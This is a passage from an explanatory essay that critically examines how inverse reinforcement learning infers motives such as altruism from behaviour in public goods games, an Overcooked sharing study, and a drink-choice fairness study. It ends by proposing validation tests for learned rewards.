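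They first sorted people by the shape of their contributions over time, using dynamic time warping, a distance measure that stretches or compresses two series to line them up. Suppose one player gives 10 tokens for three rounds and then nothing, while another gives 10 for six rounds and then nothing. Compared round by round, the two differ by 10 tokens in each of three rounds. After warping they don't differ at all, so the method can put them in the same type even if cooperation broke down at different times in their groups. Each record also included the rest of the group's average contribution, so people had to match in what they experienced as well as in what they did.

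The result was six clusters, which look like this in the ten-round games:

| Type | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Free riders | Almost nothing throughout |
| Switchers | Large and small amounts, often changing from one round to the next |
| Threshold switchers | Nearly everything, then a sudden and lasting drop at any point in the game |
| Farsighted free riders | A lot at first, then gradually less, and nothing near the end |
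| Unconditional cooperators | A lot, even when others give little |
| Consistent cooperators | Nearly everything, in groups where others also give a lot |

They then fitted a form of inverse Q-learning to each cluster. A Q-learner keeps a table with the estimated value of every action in every state, and inverse Q-learning looks for the reward that would make a person's recorded actions most probable if she chose from such a table. The state was the others' average contribution and the action was the player's own, each divided into five ranges. The method also allows a person to have more than one reward function, which Hausladen and colleagues call intentions, and to switch between them from round to round. After each action, the probability that intention k is active becomes

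$$P_t(k)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_j \Lambda_{jk}\,P_{t-1}(j)$$

where πₖ is the behaviour that intention k leads to and Λ_jk is the chance of moving from intention j to intention k.

Suppose a cooperative intention leads to a large gift 80 per cent of the time and a defecting one 10 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely at first. One large gift raises the probability of the cooperative intention to 89 per cent. If intentions last from one round to the next 95 per cent of the time, a small gift in the next round lowers that probability to only 56 per cent. If they change half the time, it falls to 18 per cent. The estimated chance of switching therefore determines whether the model treats a small gift as a lapse or as a change of mind.

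For free riders and both kinds of steady cooperator, the inferred intention hardly changed after the early rounds. Switchers, by contrast, had a 39 to 48 per cent chance of switching in each round. Their gifts correlated only weakly with what others gave (0.14, against 0.41 for everyone else). Switchers made up 628 of the 2,938 people, or 21.4 per cent.

### Are Switchers a type?

The figure of 21.4 per cent depends heavily on one study, which had groups of 10, 40 or 100 people and supplied all the seven-round games. Those games included 456 of the 628 Switchers. Switchers were 41 per cent of players in the seven-round games, 34 per cent in the ten-round games, 10 per cent in the twenty-round games and absent from the thirty-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people are uncertain at first and settle on a strategy with experience. But the short games also had the largest groups,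 in which one person's gift hardly affects the average, and some of the twenty-round games allowed players to punish one another.

Part of the decline may be a statistical artefact. One of the three criteria for Switchers is a correlation below 0.15 between intentions in consecutive rounds. The usual estimate of such a correlation is too low in short series. If the true value is 0.3, the estimate averages close to 0 over seven rounds and about 0.23 over thirty, so the same behaviour could meet the criterion in a short game and fail it in a long one.

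A more basic problem is that frequent switching looks the same as noise. If a player has a 50 per cent chance of changing intention after every round, her last intention doesn't predict her next one. Her gifts have the same probabilities as those of someone with one unchanging reward who chooses very noisily, and no amount of data could distinguish the two. When the chance of switching is 39 to 48 per cent, the difference is small. Hausladen and colleagues say that the switching is not noise, but they also attribute the model's poorer fit for Switchers to more random behaviour.

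The data also do not clearly favour two intentions. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, rose by 75 when a second intention was added, so it favoured one. Predictions of unseen choices kept improving up to five intentions, the most tested. The researchers chose two because adding the second intention improved predictions most and raised the criterion least.

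The clusters are loose. They account for 29.5 per cent of the variation in people's trajectories, and 26.9 per cent of people are closer on average to another cluster than to their own. Free riders and consistent cooperators form fairly tight groups, but Switchers score 0.00 on a scale where 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means a person is as close to the next cluster as to their own.

To test stability, Hausladen and colleagues repeated the clustering 100 times, each on a random 80 per cent of the players. The new clusters agreed closely with the original ones, scoring 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. But players landed in their original cluster only 29.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. These results are hard to reconcile, but perhaps the second comes from matching clusters by number, which an algorithm can assign differently on every run.

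### A cooperative intention can be a selfish plan

Even where the types are clear, the intentions may not be people's actual motives. Hausladen and colleagues named the two intentions by comparing them with people's contributions, so "cooperative" means little more than "leads to large contributions". They acknowledge that similar contributions can come from different motives.

Suppose a selfish player in a ten-round game gives everything for eight rounds to keep the others giving, and then gives nothing. Her goal stays the same throughout, but the state contains only what the others gave, not the round number, so in the model she gives both everything and nothing in the same state. With one fixed reward, the model can explain this only as noise, but with two it infers a switch from a cooperative intention to a defecting one. This probably describes many of the farsighted free riders, whose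 behaviour Hausladen and colleagues compare with earlier accounts of players who "feed the cow" before milking it.

Treating the others' contributions as a state also makes other people part of the environment, as in single-agent IRL. Because the model includes future rewards, it can account for the possibility that contributing now may lead others to contribute more later. But it estimates that effect from what usually happened next, not from what the player expected. A player who contributed because she wrongly expected the others to follow her example would look as if she enjoyed contributing.

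Hausladen and colleagues conclude from the Switchers that partners should be patient, because brief defections often reverse, but they did not test whether patience helps. If Switchers respond to others as weakly as the correlation suggests, they would return to giving whether or not anyone was patient. Patience could still keep other members of the group from giving up.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

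*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI system could learn a cultural group's altruism by observing its members. People played a version of Overcooked, the game used in the earlier simulations with three chefs. Their partner was a program, not a real person as in public goods games.

Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second chef in the neighbouring kitchen had to walk further for onions and called for help when passing the shared counter empty-handed. The player could leave an onion there, but doing so left less time for their own soups. According to the University of Washington, where the team works, players did not know that the other chef was a bot.

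The 300 players all lived in the United States; 110 identified as Latino and 190 as White. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues cut the recordings of this round into 2,958 clips, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her own pot or on the shared counter. The player shared the onion in 476 clips. They used maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network to learn one reward function for each group. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the reward learned from White players.

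In all six new kitchen layouts, the reward learned from Latino players gave sharing more weight, relative to cooking, than the reward learned from White players. In a separate donation problem, an agent repeatedly chose whether to keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino players' reward donated more often than the agent with the White players' reward.

These results show that the learned rewards can produce behaviour in new settings, but not that the behaviour is right, because no people played the new layouts or the donation problem. The donation result also follows almost directly from the set-up. Oliveira and colleagues matched "onions in pot" to "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" by hand, then carried over the values of 1, 0.27 and 0.08. An agent that gets more reward when someone else has money will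 tend to give more away.

The researchers propose testing whether Latino and White people differ in the donation game as the agents do. They also mention a reason for doubt, an experiment in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the instructions presented it as a local gift-giving custom. Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington that he expects the approach to scale with more varied data. He may be right, but more data from the same game would not show whether the learned rewards apply outside it.

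### What a scripted partner removes

Every player was paired with a bot chef with the same rules and needs, so differences between partners can't explain why one group shared more. But the bot followed those rules however generous the player was, so the data don't show how players would treat a partner who returned favours or took advantage of them.

Using a bot did not remove players' expectations, either. Someone who thought the other chef was a person might have shared in the hope of getting help later, and Oliveira and colleagues did not ask players what they believed. In the second round, players moved to the harder kitchen, where a randomly chosen half met a bot that passed them onions. In the third round, back in the easier kitchen, the players who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. One minute with a helpful partner changed sharing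 by at least as much as the difference between the two cultural groups. Training on the third round instead of the first would have produced different "values" for the same people.

Players also received a flat payment, so helping lowered their scores but not their pay. This affects how to interpret the learned weight, which measures how much a player values the other chef's onion relative to her own soup. If two players care equally about the other chef but one cares half as much about her own score, her weight will be twice as high, and she will look more altruistic even though she is only less competitive.

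### Whether an average is a value

Each agent learned from a whole group, yet most of the variation in sharing was within the groups. The standard deviations, 0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players, were larger than the averages, and the reported test statistic implies that group membership explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. Groups with different values can also have the same average. An average of 0.24 could mean that everyone shares about one onion for every four soups, or that about a quarter of players share one for every soup and the rest never share. In the second case, an agent trained on the average would not behave like any of the players.

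The groups also differed in gender mix. Women made up 78 per cent of the White players and 52 per cent of the Latino players, and men shared more. Oliveira and colleagues found that the effect of gender was twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. The cultural difference remained significant when they controlled for gender, but they did not correct the training clips for it. If the gender effect is twice the corrected difference, about a third of the raw gap comes from the mix of men and women and appears in the learned rewards as a cultural difference.

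### Choosing on behalf of others

An earlier study avoided many of these problems by removing the strategic element altogether. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, used IRL to infer how people think a decision-maker should balance the interests of others. Participants chose one drink for two hotel guests, knowing how much each guest would enjoy each drink. One set of options was:

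| Drink | Enjoyment of the two guests | Best choice for someone who wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | The guests to be as equal as possible |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | The less happy guest to do as well as possible |
| 3 | 4 and 11 | The highest total |
| 4 | 12 and 2 | The greatest enjoyment for any one guest |

The learner inferred how much weight each participant gave to these four principles from 20 such choices. In the basic version, 83 per cent of participants gave the most weight to the less happy guest, a principle called maximin. Gates and colleagues then averaged the weights inferred from half the participants on half the tables and used them to predict the other participants' choices on the other tables. These predictions were correct 73 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

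This is good evidence that the model predicts choices, but the weights are harder to interpret. Gates and colleagues required the weights to add up to 1 and scaled each principle so that its best drink also scored 1. The model therefore can't give any drink more than a 48 per cent chance of being chosen, although people chose much more consistently than that. As a result, the best fit tends to put all the weight on whichever principle most clearly separates the chosen drinks from the others. When they fitted one set of weights to everybody, maximin got a weight of exactly 1 and the other principles got 0, but this doesn't show that people didn't care about the total.

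The weights also depended on the method of averaging. In another version, participants imagined that they were one of the guests, without knowing which. The average of the individual weights favoured maximin and the greatest enjoyment for one guest. A single set of weights for everybody gave 0.52 to maximin, 0.48 to the total and nothing to the greatest enjoyment for one guest.

Gates and colleagues also asked some participants to choose two drinks in a row for the same guests. Serving drink 3 and then drink 4 gives the guests totals of 16 and 13, which is better for the less happy guest than serving drink 2 twice, which gives 10 and 16. A learner that interpreted each choice separately would infer that the participant cared about the total the first time and about one guest's pleasure the second time. Maximin explained the participants' choices better when Gates and colleagues added the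 two drinks together, which suggests that people were following one plan. Interpreting choices separately could also make a person with a steady aim look like a Switcher.

### Testing the learner on payoffs the experimenter set

A wrong reward can pass any single test, so a learned reward needs several. The most direct test is to give people a payoff hidden from the learner. In a public goods game, the experimenter could privately offer players a randomly assigned bonus of 0, 0.2 or 0.4 tokens for every token they give. The experimenter would give the learner the list of players with the first two bonuses to fix the scale, and the learner would have to infer the third. Random assignment should make the three groups equally altruistic on average, so altruism doesn't affect the comparison.

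An estimate far from 0.4 is an obvious failure, and so is inferring a bonus for players who don't have one. A naive learner will make the second error if those players give more only because the players with bonuses do.

Success shows that the learner can recover a monetary incentive that people know they have, but not that it can recover altruism, which nobody assigned and which may depend on how others behave.

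### Predicting play in new situations

For the next test, researchers hold the learned reward fixed and use it to predict what people will do with new partners, in larger groups or with different rates of return. For example, if a learner fits a fixed altruism weight to a conditional cooperator whose partners give little, it will predict too little giving when she plays with generous partners. Errors that all go in the same direction suggest something is missing from the reward. The reward also fails if it predicts no better than assuming people will repeat their earlier behavior.

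The test data have to be separate from the data used to build the model. Hausladen and colleagues formed their clusters from everyone's complete records before they set some people aside for testing. Each cluster's model was therefore already based partly on how the test players behaved, and to use it for a new player, a researcher would have to know her cluster before she had played. Since players in a group affect one another, setting aside whole groups is also better than setting aside individuals.

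A learned reward can predict behaviour well and still be wrong. In the maze simulations, the learner that best predicted actions in new mazes had inferred nearly worthless rewards. Correct predictions are also weak evidence for a reward if different motives would produce the same behaviour in the new situation.

### Comparing rival explanations

Researchers should also compare the learned reward with other explanations, including some that don't involve a stable reward. A player might repeat her last gift with small changes, or give less whenever her earnings fall. If such a rule predicts unseen choices equally well, the data give no reason to prefer the learned reward.

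Simulated players can show whether the comparison works. For the Switchers, a researcher could simulate players with one fixed reward and a lot of noise, using the same game lengths and group sizes, and run the whole analysis on them. If the analysis labels many of them Switchers, it can't distinguish switching from noise. Hausladen and colleagues compared their clusters with those from several other methods, but judged them mainly on how clear and easy to interpret they were.

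Winning the comparison shows only that the learned reward did better than the alternatives tested. It may also have won because it has more parameters, unless the test uses data from people whose play was not used to fit it.

### Asking people

The learned reward should also fit what people say they expect others to do. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, the quantal response model gave a benefit of 6.0, assuming that people expect others to volunteer 60 per cent of the time. If people report expecting 30 per cent, the same record implies a benefit of 3.4. A gap that large means either the reports or the expectations assumed in the model are wrong, and the researcher has to find out which before using the estimate.

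Asking people for their reasons can help distinguish motives that lead to the same choice. Gates and colleagues asked participants to justify every choice. In the basic version, people often used words such as "fair" and "balanced", but when they imagined being one of the guests, they talked about playing it safe or taking a chance. The choices were similar in the two versions, but a preference for the safer drink could reflect fairness in one and caution in the other. Asking Switchers why they stopped giving in a particular round would be just as useful, because it could help separate those who were testing the others from those who clicked at random.

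Agreement between players' stated reasons and the learned reward is limited evidence that the reward is correct. People may not know why they acted, or may give the answer that sounds best. A selfish player, for example, has a motive to say that she was being fair.

### Reporting every reward that fits

The last test is to look for other rewards that explain the data nearly as well. A researcher can fix the altruism weight at a range of values, refit everything else for each, and report every weight that fits almost as well as the best one. Like the feasible sets described earlier, these are the weights that the data do not rule out. Oliveira and colleagues could do something similar by relearning the two rewards from many random samples of their players. If the ranges around 0.27 and 0.08 overlapped heavily, the evidence for a difference in the learned values would be weaker than the evidence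 for a difference in sharing.

The test fails if the range includes answers that would lead to different decisions. For example, with the discount factor of 0.99 that Hausladen and colleagues assumed in their model, steady giving in the repeated four-player game described earlier fits any altruism weight of 0 or more.

A narrow range isn't necessarily better, because it may come from the assumptions instead of the data. A learner that ignored the future would get a narrower range from the same record, but if the player is selfish and patient, that range would exclude the true value. Researchers therefore need to repeat the calculation under different assumptions about patience, noise and what people expect of one another, and report how much the range changes.
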